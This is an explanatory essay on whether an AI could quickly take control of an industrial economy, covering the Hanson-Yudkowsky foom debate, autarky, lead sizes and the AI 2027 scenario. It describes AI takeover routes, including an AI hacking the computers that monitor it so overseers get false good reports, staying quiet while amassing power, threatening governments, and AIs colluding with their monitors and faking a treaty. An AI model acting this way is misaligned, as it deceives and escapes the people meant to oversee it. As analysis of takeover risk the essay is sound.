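# Could an AI rapidly take control of an industrial economy? The foom argument and its historical analogies

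## What exactly is being claimed?

An AI system runs on chips in a data centre. It owns none of the steelworks, ports, power stations or banks where millions of people work. How could it come to direct the economy?

Some AI researchers think an AI could take control of an industrial economy within months or a few years, and that it would then be stronger than everyone else. This idea is usually called "foom", meaning a very fast rise of one AI system from modest ability to overwhelming power. When the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at length in 2008, "very fast" meant hours to months. Defenders often cite the Second World War, when governments switched civilian industries to making weapons. Critics answer that the war is an odd precedent for a takeover by a machine, because those governments could already give orders.

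Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same few words for different things. The broadest term, "takeoff", means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether quickly or slowly. Foom is a takeoff that is very fast and happens mainly inside one system. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence, the stage beyond takeoff, as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The scenario centres on a fictional company, OpenBrain, and runs from the data centre to the factory floor. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as one possible future among many. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median guesses were somewhat later, and they thought the key stretch of progress could plausibly run five times slower or faster.

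The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such an advantage is relative, since a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating rivals may also be much harder than destroying them, since a state with nuclear missiles can ruin other countries without being able to control them.

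Economic control is the power to decide in practice how factories, workers, materials and money are used, with or without legal ownership. A plant manager can have some of this power without holding shares, and an owner has none if the manager ignores every instruction. In *AI 2027*, the AI still needs permission for high-level decisions in mid-2028, but the authorities almost always follow its recommendations. Whether this amounts to control depends on what would happen if the authorities refused a recommendation and tried to enforce their refusal.

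### The five steps

The claim has five parts, and each could be true or false whatever one thinks of the others.

1. One AI system gains a large lead in ability.
2. It obtains command over people, money and plant.
3. Existing industry turns to its purposes.
4. That industry expands itself.
5. The AI no longer needs human cooperation.

Evidence about the lead comes mostly from the AI industry. How far is the best system ahead of the runner-up, and how much does AI speed up the research that produces its successor? In *AI 2027*, by September 2027, 300,000 copies of OpenBrain's model think at about fifty times human speed and get through a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A Chinese rival is two months behind, which at that pace is a long way. If real competitors stayed level with one another instead, the claim would be in trouble at the outset, unless the AIs made common cause.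 (In the scenario they eventually do.)

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group thread on Bostrom's chapter, includes an argument about how large the lead would have to be. The starting estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output (a billion dollars times 10,000 is ten trillion), and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that nobody has to beat the whole world, since control of the armies of the northern hemisphere might be more than enough. That seems right, but anyone who argues that a smaller lead is enough must then show that the AI could take control of the particular things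 that matter.

Command depends on who has the authority to sign contracts, move money and dismiss staff, and on whether anyone can take those powers back. Wealth doesn't guarantee this authority. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its productive assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by describing an AI that does ordinary lobbying and office politics extremely well, until the government creates special economic zones and lets it act as central planner there. Evidence for this step would be cases where people handed over such authority and then could not recover it.

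Past cases are most directly relevant to converting existing industry to new purposes. Wartime production records show how long factories took to switch products and what delayed them. They can't show whether an AI would be giving the orders. In the scenario, the AI directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to every detail of factory construction.

Whether industry could then expand itself is more a matter of engineering and accounting. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call such expansion an industrial explosion, meaning accelerating growth of physical output once machines can build more machines with little or no human labour. The relevant evidence includes construction times and growth calculations. New power plants and high-tech factories take around one to three years to build, excluding permits, and Tesla's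 factory in Shanghai took ten months. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* (2026) starts from the finding that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double roughly every year, but that calculation does not cover who would own the machines.

The remaining question is how much the AI would still depend on human cooperation. Answering it would take a list of the jobs that still need people and a rough idea of how fast that list is shrinking. *The industrial explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes a process that begins with human labourers working under AI direction, before fully autonomous robot factories arrive. A general strike could presumably stop the process at that stage. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect people to help build the first capable general-purpose robots, which would make the start fairly gradual. In *AI 2027*, the dependence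 is almost over by late 2029, when only a few niche human industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy.

Because the claim is about speed, the slowest step matters most. The steps may overlap, but if an AI gained control in a week and still needed human labour for ten years, people would have ten years to withdraw it. Strong evidence for one step also doesn't carry over to the others. For example, proving that robot factories can double every year would not establish whether a government would let an AI run them.

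### Growth, control and harm

People discussing foom often conflate fast economic growth, a change in who controls the economy, and harm to people. Any of these can happen without the others.

Suppose a group of investors builds factories in which robots make more robots and more factories. Output doubles every year, the investors decide what the factories make, the government taxes them, and nobody gets hurt. This growth is explosive, but humans still control it. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026) uses a very similar arrangement as a toy problem, in which investors divert part of the economy's output into production staffed entirely by robots.

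Now suppose output stays flat. Ministers and managers routinely approve whatever an AI recommends, and over the years they have let go the staff who could have checked its work or done without it. The AI now decides where the steel goes, so control has passed to it even though economic growth has not changed and no one has been physically harmed.

Or suppose an AI shuts down the power grid in January, and thousands of people die before engineers switch the AI off in February. The AI has done terrible harm without gaining control of anything.

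In *AI 2027* all three happen, but years apart. The scenario marks December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The special zones produce a million robots a month only by the end of 2028. In late 2029 there are cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, with "leaders still leading, managers still managing", at least for show. The AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Anyone in that world who was watching for harm or a factory boom would have noticed the loss of control too late.

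MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Christiano's test for a slow takeoff: world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. The test is precise, but it measures growth, so a world could pass or fail it with either an AI or human institutions in control.

Forecasts of AI control also differ from forecasts of harm. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected past cases as rough starting points for estimating both. The resulting probabilities of AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, while the figures for AI control over the resources that humans now have ranged from 5% to 60%. Many of the control figures are shares, such as the share of assets that governments or corporations hold, so 20% is closer to AI holding a fifth of all resources than to a one-in-five chance that AI rules. Freitas-Groff also notes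 that a takeover in this sense could in theory increase human potential.

An AI might act for itself, or it might act for a company or a state. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat AI takeover and human takeover as separate dangers. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) focus on human takeover, in which a head of state, a general or the boss of an AI company seizes a country with AI help. They point out that even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that an AI workforce loyal to one person would remove that check. A human usurper would therefore benefit as much as an AI from not needing human cooperation. Forethought raises a national version, in which fast industrial growth gives the leading country a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. The command step would take such a government very little extra effort, because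 it can already tax, requisition and conscript.

One way to distinguish an AI-enabled coup from an AI takeover is to ask whether the AI would stop if the leader told it to. If it would, the leader holds the power. In the discussion beneath *AI-enabled coups*, one participant raised a harder case, in which a human leader sincerely believes he is in charge, but AIs that are almost certain to win keep him in place because he is convenient for international politics. The participants did not settle what to call this. By the test above, it is an AI takeover, though nobody could know that until the leader told the AIs to stop.

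### Why people argue from history

No AI has ever taken control of an economy, so people reason by analogy from earlier occasions when somebody quickly redirected or seized one. The set of past cases that a forecaster chooses as a guide to a new one is called a reference class. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes the strict form of this method as estimating the probability of an event from how often similar events occurred in similar situations.

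Forecasting from past cases can work very well. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, retells a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Yudkowsky argues that their record was a better guide than their plans because there were many past cases, they resembled one another, and the new case resembled them just as closely.

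An AI takeover would differ too much from past events to be treated as just another member of any reference class. In the same essay, Yudkowsky describes "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Hanson had classed advanced AI with the arrival of farming and industry, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could as easily class it with the origin of life and conclude that nearly every forecast is too conservative. Five years earlier, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) had complained to Hanson that people tend to choose such analogies after deciding what the result ought to be. Kokotajlo reports someone arguing that, since nobody has seen an AI takeoff, past cases are all we have to go on. The reply was that this is backwards, because past cases would be far more useful if some of them were AI takeoffs.

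Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but not fatal, because some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. Still, the figures partly support the sceptics. In the class "a newly capable species arrives", the newcomer's share of resources ranges from less than one part in ten billion to a half, depending on what one counts, so it is hard to anchor an estimate on that class.

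Still, a historical case can be useful without yielding a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* says that such arguments vary widely in strength. At one end, engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. At the other, an analogy establishes no more than minimal plausibility. The article also gives the example of Darwin, who said that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He thought that was reason enough to check how many facts the hypothesis explained.

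Historical cases of industrial takeover can be used to show what is possible or to estimate how fast it could happen, and these uses need different evidence. One good case is enough to show that an economy can be redirected without waiting for a generation of new factories, even if the person citing it went looking for it. But a hand-picked case is almost useless for estimating how fast an AI could do the same. That estimate would also need to include the slow and failed attempts, and some reason to think that whatever set the pace then would still set it now.

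*AI 2027* compares its robot build-up to the conversion of civilian economies in the Second World War, then says the build-up would go faster because superintelligences would manage it. The war can support the comparison, but the claim of greater speed also assumes that the factories of the 1940s were held back by their management. If they were instead short of machine tools, steel and trained workers, a smarter manager would have gained much less.

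## How did the original foom debate argue the point?

In 2008, Yudkowsky worried about a group that would build its own factories and so would not need to convert anyone else's. He and Hanson argued about this late that year on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and the posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Much of the book concerns the nature of intelligence. The economic dispute is narrower and concerns whether a small group could cut itself off from the world economy and still outgrow it.

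Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good for improving one another. UberTool uses its tools to make better ones, keeping them secret and selling almost nothing until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He was right about where computing was going years before almost everyone else, but he gained little from it. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have saved the team,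 because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but he argued that this was because the self-improvement loop was weak. Better software did not make the programmers much better at thinking. It also ran on chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and Engelbart's team could not improve either the chips or the power supply.

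### Doing without suppliers

In his post *Total Nano Domination* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what would happen if a group did not need Intel or the electric company. His test case is molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of machines that build goods, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. The argument has five steps, and each needs its own premise.

1. A machine that builds things from atoms can find its parts in the matter around it, and if it can build solar cells it can power itself. This assumes that such machines are possible and can work with ordinary materials.
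2. Its owners therefore stop needing suppliers. For that, the machine has to make every part of itself. One that makes 99% of itself still needs somebody to sell it the last computer chip.
3. The owners' improvements then compound in private. Each round of improvement has to be big enough to produce the next, and outside discoveries can't matter much, or the group would lose by keeping to itself.
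4. A short head start becomes an enormous one. This works only if the group's capacity doubles many times before anyone catches up.
5. With that much capacity, the group can rule. But it also needs weapons or means of surveillance, and somebody has to design them.

Yudkowsky doubted that a one-week lead in a race among a hundred groups would be decisive, even though he cited a calculation by Robert Freitas that some self-reproducing machines could spread through the Earth in two days. He argued that factories full of tiny robots do not amount to a government, and that a week may be far too short to design the weapons. Self-reproduction also comes in degrees. By the time one country has machines that can reproduce using only what they find in nature, others will have machines that need only simple raw materials, and the nuclear missiles will still be in their silos.

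A commenter on the post asked whether Panama could have conquered the world in 1945 if it had been the only nuclear power. The reply was that nobody would have dared attack Panama, but that it probably had too few people and too few ways of delivering the bombs. This is a fair test of the argument's last step, which fails here because an overwhelming weapon can make a small country safe without enabling it to govern anyone else.

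Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, with no country ever jumping ahead. His main reason was that debugging is hard. People control every bit inside a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers to make computers do what people want.

He then added a second technology, human minds copied into software. Suppose one country is a day ahead of its rivals in making copies sane enough to do research, and the copies run at ten thousand times human speed. An hour then gives them more than a year of thinking. If they use that time to reach a hundred thousand times human speed, the next hour gives them more than ten years. One reader asked how much research time is spent thinking and how much is spent running programs and doing experiments. Would faster minds get results sooner from a particle collider? The post doesn't answer this, which leaves a gap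 in the argument, because a researcher who thinks for a year while a one-hour experiment runs still has only one result.

Yudkowsky did not really believe in this scenario either. He concluded from it that, in general, races become less stable as one group does more of its own production and research. A laboratory battery that is 50% better is minor news today because somebody has to build a factory before it matters. If everyone could rebuild everything at once, the same result might set off a military crisis. He expected AI to be worse than nanotechnology, with bigger gaps between projects and less trade between them, because AIs of different designs would have trouble using each other's improvements.

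### The autarky objection

Hanson replied with extracts from an older essay, *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 2001). Autarky is economic self-sufficiency, and Hanson thinks futurists expect far too much of it. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used. He suspects that people who imagine space colonies or all-purpose nanofactories are unconsciously modeling them on those groups. Modern wealth comes instead from specialists far apart who make parts for one another and keep getting better at their own work.

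By Hanson's figures, manufacturing took about 15% of GDP at the time, and the physical capital used in it, such as machinery, took about 5%. Nanotechnology's control over atoms could directly make only that capital cheap. If the capital became free and nothing else changed, the economy would save about 5% of GDP. Saving much more would require one device that also automated quality control, waste handling and error recovery. Hanson pointed out that building it would take far more advanced AI than anyone had.

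That last point is weaker against AI than against nanotechnology, since foom assumes the advanced AI from the start. Hanson's argument about innovation is stronger. Smaller chips keep getting harder to design, but the industry keeps succeeding because a richer world can spend more on the problem. A group that withdraws from the world economy loses that help. It could still take over the world only if progress in its field depended solely on advances in that field, a small team could keep producing those advances, and the results gave it enough power to do so. According to Hanson, the world had not yet seen such a technology.

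In the comments, Yudkowsky conceded that automating a single operation gains little while people still run the others. He guessed that automation would spread gradually until, in some places, the last operators disappeared. Hanson answered that automation does not imply local production, since automated plants can specialise and ship parts to each other as staffed ones do. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does most of its work on its own general-purpose chip, even though sending a job to a distant specialised machine costs almost nothing. The example is a good one, but making the chip itself requires one of the most elaborate supply chains on Earth.

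Hanson never said that autarky is impossible. The question for him is whether anyone would choose it, given what it costs, and for a firm that wants to make money the answer is usually no. An AI that expected people to cut off its electricity might have other priorities, and might accept a much poorer economy in exchange for one that nobody could switch off. But it would still have to survive the poor years. A self-sufficient enclave that grows more slowly than its neighbours is no threat to them, so the autarky objection does real damage to the claim that a small group could cut itself off early and win. It does much less to the idea of an AI that trades with everyone for as long as trade pays, and stops when it no longer needs to. (How soon it could stop is a separate forecast.)

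### When does a technology become a war?

Two days after the autarky post, Hanson published *Total Tech Wars*. Every new technology makes some people richer than others, so anybody can describe its development as a race, and then describe the race as a war. In a total war, each side believes that the other wants complete victory and that surrender is unacceptable. It stops cooperating, stops tolerating dissent at home, and puts everything into growth and fighting. Hanson warned that such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. If a laboratory expects its rivals to use AI to crush it, it has good reason to hide its work and hurry, which gives its rivals reason to do the same.

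Hanson granted that one group could suddenly get very rich, for instance by finding the last piece needed to copy human minds when computers were already far cheaper than human wages. But he said most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely do others much harm by spending what they have won. Governments have also wasted a lot of money on races they told themselves they had to win. He wanted firms to pursue profit and let themselves depend on one another, and he asked people not to talk about total war so loosely that they started one.

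Yudkowsky disliked the phrase, and in the comments he sorted fields into three kinds instead. In the first, nobody gets far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. In the second, one competitor will pull away through compound growth unless they all share. In the third, a single discovery could let its owner take over even after years of sharing. Hanson's self-fulfilling wars fit only the second kind, where sharing makes the difference. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in the second kind and AI in the third.

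To show what an AI with different values would do in that position, he gave it a choice between trading, worth 10, and taking over the universe, worth 1,000. If a failed takeover is worth nothing, the AI should try whenever its chance of success is above 1%. But that result depends on the 1,000. If the universe were worth only 11 to an AI already comfortable at 10, it should trade unless its chance of success were above 90%. The example also assumes that a takeover is possible, which is what Hanson doubted.

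In his reply post, *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to give one local group the option of becoming what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. Whether a technology does this is a question of fact, separate from how the group would use the option. The group could decline it, or take it without hurting anybody. Yudkowsky also thought a world without a singleton could be much worse, with powerful agents spending most of their resources on defence and nobody able to stop the cruellest of them. If no AI could get far enough ahead to take over, he would try to reach a similar order by constitutional means, with a majority in control.

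The distinction didn't persuade Hanson. He wrote that announcing a plan to build an AI that will take over the world sounds like declaring total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. As Yudkowsky said, whether AI permits a takeover doesn't depend on how people talk. But rivals respond to announced intentions long before anyone finds out whether a takeover is possible, so Hanson was right that the talk could do harm even if it never was.

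### How far ahead could one team get?

In 2017 Hanson restated the foom scenario in a form that is easier to test. In this version, a small team has an AI, and both are tiny on a world scale. The team finds a big improvement in the AI's design, or the AI grows past some threshold where size suddenly becomes an advantage. The better AI helps find more improvements, while everyone else improves much less. Soon it outdoes the rest of the world combined at some mix of innovating and stealing resources while protecting its own. It uses this advantage to acquire more resources, until it outweighs the whole world economy.

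Stated this way, the scenario requires much more than machines becoming very clever. AI could soon far surpass people, and the economy could grow extremely fast, without any one team pulling far ahead of the others. Hanson compared AIs to firms and cities, which are already more powerful than most individuals and, in his view, smarter. Law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep firms and cities under control. These constraints would fail against an AI that had become more powerful than everyone who might enforce them, but Hanson saw little reason to expect such an AI.

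Hanson's most persuasive reason is about timing. In a 2008 post, *Stuck In Throat*, he wrote that the hardest thing to believe was that growth could be so fast, such as doubling every hour, that rivals would have no time to catch up or react. If two groups grow at the same rate and one starts earlier, the leader is always larger by a factor of 2^(head start ÷ doubling time). The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, on his figures, so a year's head start makes the leader about 5% larger. With a doubling time of one year, a two-month head start makes it 12% larger. With a doubling time of one hour, a one-day head start makes it nearly 17 million times larger. A group could also win by growing faster than its rivals for a long time, but it would have to stop them from copying whatever makes it faster.

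Hanson argued from history that competitors would copy a leading AI project's advances. He thought only three bursts of mutually improving tools had ever changed the world economy's growth rate much. When life began, one form eliminated every trace of the others, but the spread of farming and industry left competitors much less unequal. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily, especially between people who share standards.

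Yudkowsky asked what distinguished Engelbart's project from two earlier takeovers that succeeded, by the first living things and by human brains. If those are included, the great transitions divide evenly between winner-take-all and widely shared. Leaks are a sensible explanation of the difference, but they explain only a handful of cases that Hanson already knew about. Engelbart's project is a single failure, and his human researchers thought no faster in 1970 than in 1962. This history is a good reason to put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a runaway lead, but it is weak evidence about a workforce that one company can copy and speed up.

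Humanity could also lose control without any single AI project gaining a large lead. Farmers displaced hunters even though no one farm got far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that many AI projects might likewise stay level, trade with each other, and reach a deal that left humanity out. Hanson answered in 2017 that every generation slowly loses control of the world to its successors, and that preventing this seemed very hard and not obviously worth doing. One can accept Hanson's argument about local leads and still find that loss of control alarming.

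### The premises in late 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky have returned to the subject several times. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a live debate in 2011 and an exchange in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. In 2017 Hanson still thought foom was much less likely than Yudkowsky did. In autumn 2026 his posts on *Overcoming Bias* (Hanson) are mostly about how cultures drift into bad values, though one from September is titled "Don't Other AIs". Yudkowsky remains very pessimistic. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of an August debate with the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, he says superalignment, the task of making a superintelligence safe, is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving strongly disagreed. Yudkowsky's claim is about whether people could control such an AI, and it would matter just as much if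 several companies built one at about the same time.

The assumption that a small team could pull ahead has aged worst. Leading models now come out of data centres that cost billions of dollars, and scale matters for ideas too. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses breakthroughs that pay off only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An unknown group with a brilliant idea might therefore be unable to tell that it was brilliant. This counts against anything like UberTool, but not against a very large company. In 2008 Hanson himself listed several things that let one competitor dominate, including unequal resources and earlier wins that make later ones easier, and an industry with such huge costs has plenty of both.

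So far, competition has looked more like what Hanson expected. OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok come from rival companies, and none has left the others behind. Leaks help keep them close, which puts people who worry about AI in an awkward position. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano argues that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. This may well be good advice, but tight security would also remove one of the main things that, on Hanson's account, keep a leader from pulling far ahead. And if Beijing saw it as preparation for a decisive win, it could lead to the total war Hanson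 described.

Yudkowsky was closer to right about generality. Hanson doubted in 2008 that a single measure of "smarts" could cover what different AIs can do. He also admired Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and expected serious AI efforts to import its contents. The leading language models instead learned from enormous amounts of text, and one model can write software, summarise a debate and answer questions about anthropology. This makes it more plausible that one improvement could help many industries at once. But Yudkowsky, at least in Hanson's summary, expected deep mathematical insight to lead to a far better design, whereas much of the progress came from data and computing power, which anyone with enough money can buy.

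The speed of self-improvement is still in dispute. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues that models will become central to AI research, but that friction and repetition will cancel much of the gain, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) concedes that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work, but Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts them at about 20%. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. In 2008, giving such numbers would have placed a forecaster far toward Yudkowsky's side.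 None of them is a forecast that one project will outgrow the world, but they make Hanson's confidence in slow growth harder to share.

The current version of the argument has also dropped the nanofactory. Tillman and Davidson discuss a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms without any new chips or data centres. A company could then do nearly all of its research in-house while still buying all its chips and electricity from others. This avoids Hanson's objection as it applies to the lead in ability, because the self-improvement loop no longer depends on a factory. But other people still own the factories, and the AI would have to get those people to do what it wanted.

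## How could an AI come to direct factories and workers it does not own?

An AI that wanted the output of a steelworks could buy the company, manage it on the owners' behalf, or get a government to put it in charge. It could also advise the people who make these decisions, or break into the computers they depend on. Every route except the break-in requires someone's agreement. The AI's chances depend on who must agree, how long they take to decide, and whether they can reverse the decision later.

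### Money, management and advice

Buying a company is a familiar way to gain control of its factories and workers, but it is slow. A computer program can't hold shares in its own name, so the AI would need a firm with human directors to hold them. The sellers would have to agree, and for a big purchase so would competition regulators, who can take many months. Afterwards the directors might stop following the AI's instructions, or a court might freeze the firm's assets. The AI would also need enormous sums from profits or investors to pay for the shares. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel's interview about how an AI takeover might work, the researcher Carl Shulman thought an AI could steal enough money online to hire people for particular jobs, but that tens of billions of dollars would not build a military on the scale of a nation's.

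An AI can direct factories and their workers without owning anything if the owners ask it to. In *AI 2027*, Wall Street puts trillions of dollars into new factories that the AI plans and manages. The AI decides what to build, even though the investors keep the shares.

An AI needs a good record to get this kind of job. In the scenario, OpenBrain's staff at first doubt their model's advice on how to divide up the company's resources, but their doubts fade as its short-term decisions turn out well. Managers transfer power by delegating one task after another, without ever voting to do so. The pace depends on how quickly they see results. Owners can judge a scheduling system in a few weeks, but they may need years to learn whether a new plant is in the right place. They might therefore hand over scheduling long before they had any reason to hand over investment planning. One expensive failure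 could also end the arrangement, if the owners had kept people who could take over. A good record is also weak evidence of loyalty, since even a disloyal manager who wants a promotion has reason to behave well until then.

Although Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are prominent sceptics about AI takeover, they doubt the obvious safeguard of having a person approve every decision. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Columbia, 2025), they argue that the person usually ends up approving decisions without real scrutiny, or else the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. They also expect market forces to help, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. That seems right for an error-prone AI, but market forces give much less protection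 against one that does excellent work while pursuing other goals.

Influence through advice is harder to notice. The AI needs access to officials and a reputation for being right, and the officials only have to keep following recommendations that are mostly good. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that tests of AI persuasion have used tiny stakes, such as getting someone to give a £20 bonus to charity. The criticism is fair, but an adviser rarely has to ask people to act against their own interests. In *AI 2027*, the AI gives officials better advice than anyone else can, trades favours between them, and plays down arguments for actions that would weaken it. *AI 2027* also notes that the plot would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate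 lobbyist.

Within a few months, the AI in the story knows everything important happening in the government. This route is vulnerable because officials can ask somebody else. It works best when nearly everyone consults the same AI, or when different AIs have a common reason to give the same answer.

### A government that fears a rival

A government can move faster than any buyer because it can order factories to change what they make, as many governments did in wartime. An AI could benefit from this only if the government feared a rival and believed that AI management was the quickest way to keep up. The head of government and the generals would have to agree, and usually a legislature would have to approve the money. Signing the order might take days, but building the factories would take much longer.

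Shulman thinks the danger grows as rival countries catch up with the leader. A country that is a year or two ahead can put off building a robot army that might overthrow it. Once that lead is gone, each side may decide that waiting is too risky. Close competition is therefore less reassuring than it looked in Hanson's argument against foom, because although it stops one project from outgrowing the world, it also gives governments a reason to hand their industry over to AI.

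An AI could gain authority indirectly, through the company that developed it. In the scenario, the White House draws up a plan in August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. The plan would take data centres from the trailing AI companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The government would be strengthening a company run by people, but the AI would gain too if it already ran much of the company.

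This route fails if the rivals agree on limits, or if the government can still withdraw its permission. Withdrawal is practical only if someone else can run the factories immediately, even though it formally takes just a signature, because a government that still fears its rival will not want to stop production even for a week.

### Taking over computers and bargaining with people

Shulman puts computer security first among the ways an AI could take over. The software that trains an AI, monitors it and limits what it can do runs on computers. If the AI gained control of those computers, it could alter the monitoring so that its makers kept getting good reports while it did things they would otherwise have corrected. Shulman thinks people could lose control at this point without knowing it, long before any robot disobeyed an order.

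A break-in could be quick and requires no one's agreement, but it gives the AI servers rather than an economy, and people can find and destroy servers. A break-in is also much more useful for stopping a factory than for running one. An intruder might shut down a rolling mill in minutes, but producing steel there for a year would require ore, repairs and workers who kept turning up. Most of those workers would presumably stop coming once they knew an intruder was giving the orders.

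Shulman therefore thinks an AI with this kind of control might do best to stay quiet. People would keep supplying it with computing power and building robots, believing that everything was going well. Eventually somebody would give an order to a largely automated army, and it would not obey. So even the route that begins with a theft depends on years, or at least months, of willing human work.

An AI might not be able to wait, because it could expect its makers to replace it with a newer model or discover what it had done. In that case, Shulman suggested, it could bargain with governments that had fallen behind, offering advanced technology in exchange for server farms and the means to build robots. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman answered that each government would worry about somebody else accepting the offer, and that the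 AI could add threats. If it could credibly threaten mass destruction, other countries might hesitate to attack its servers.

In Shulman's account, the threat would give the AI influence and time, but he doesn't claim it would be enough to take over the world. He treats threats as one tool that an AI would combine with persuasion, money and hacking. The bargain has an obvious flaw for the government, since an AI that no longer needed its ally would have little reason to keep its promises. A careful government would keep control of the power supply, though a desperate one might not feel able to insist on that.

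### The sequence in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo warns that a model called Agent-4 may be working against its makers. The scenario then splits into two endings in October 2027, depending on whether people keep using the model. In the "slowdown" ending, people remain in control. In the "race" ending, the AI uses most of the routes above, and someone gives it what it needs at almost every stage.

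| When | What people agree to | Why they agree |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | A joint committee of the company and the government votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | The evidence against it is inconclusive, and a Chinese rival is two months behind |
| November 2027 | The committee gives its successor, Agent-5, more freedom in business, lobbying and defence research | Agent-5 offers a decisive win over China |
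| December 2027 | Cabinet-level officials, powerful members of Congress and military leaders consult Agent-5 directly, often for hours a day | It is the best adviser they have ever had |
| 2028 | The US and China create special economic zones with AI as central planner, and the US military takes humans out of the loop | In both countries the AI warns that the other side is building terrifying weapons |
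| 2029 | Both governments replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1 | They want to end the arms race, and the new AI is supposed to want both countries to flourish |
| Early 2030 | Governments let the robot economy spread into areas that people still use | Trillions of dollars are at stake, and the AI has captured the government and the media |
| Mid-2030 | Nothing | The AI kills almost everyone |

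The 2029 treaty is a sham because the two AIs designed Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between their own goals. They did not want to fight each other.

By that stage they also have little need for force against people. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through existing institutions instead. It breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it. Violence comes only once Consensus-1 runs the factories and the armies.

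This makes the story more believable than one in which an AI defeats the world's armies from a data centre, but it also means that many people have to agree. If each of the six decisions before the killing independently had an 80% chance of going the AI's way, all six would do so only about 26% of the time. The decisions are not independent, because after 2027 the same AI advises many of the people who decide, and each concession makes the next harder to refuse. The early decisions therefore matter most, and the first is a close vote. If two committee members had voted the other way, the company would have stopped using Agent-4.

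The committee is also badly informed. OpenBrain uses older AIs to monitor Agent-5, but one of them is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. An outside group with its own tools and the power to stop the project would make this ending considerably harder to reach.

### Do takeover stories skip the hard parts?

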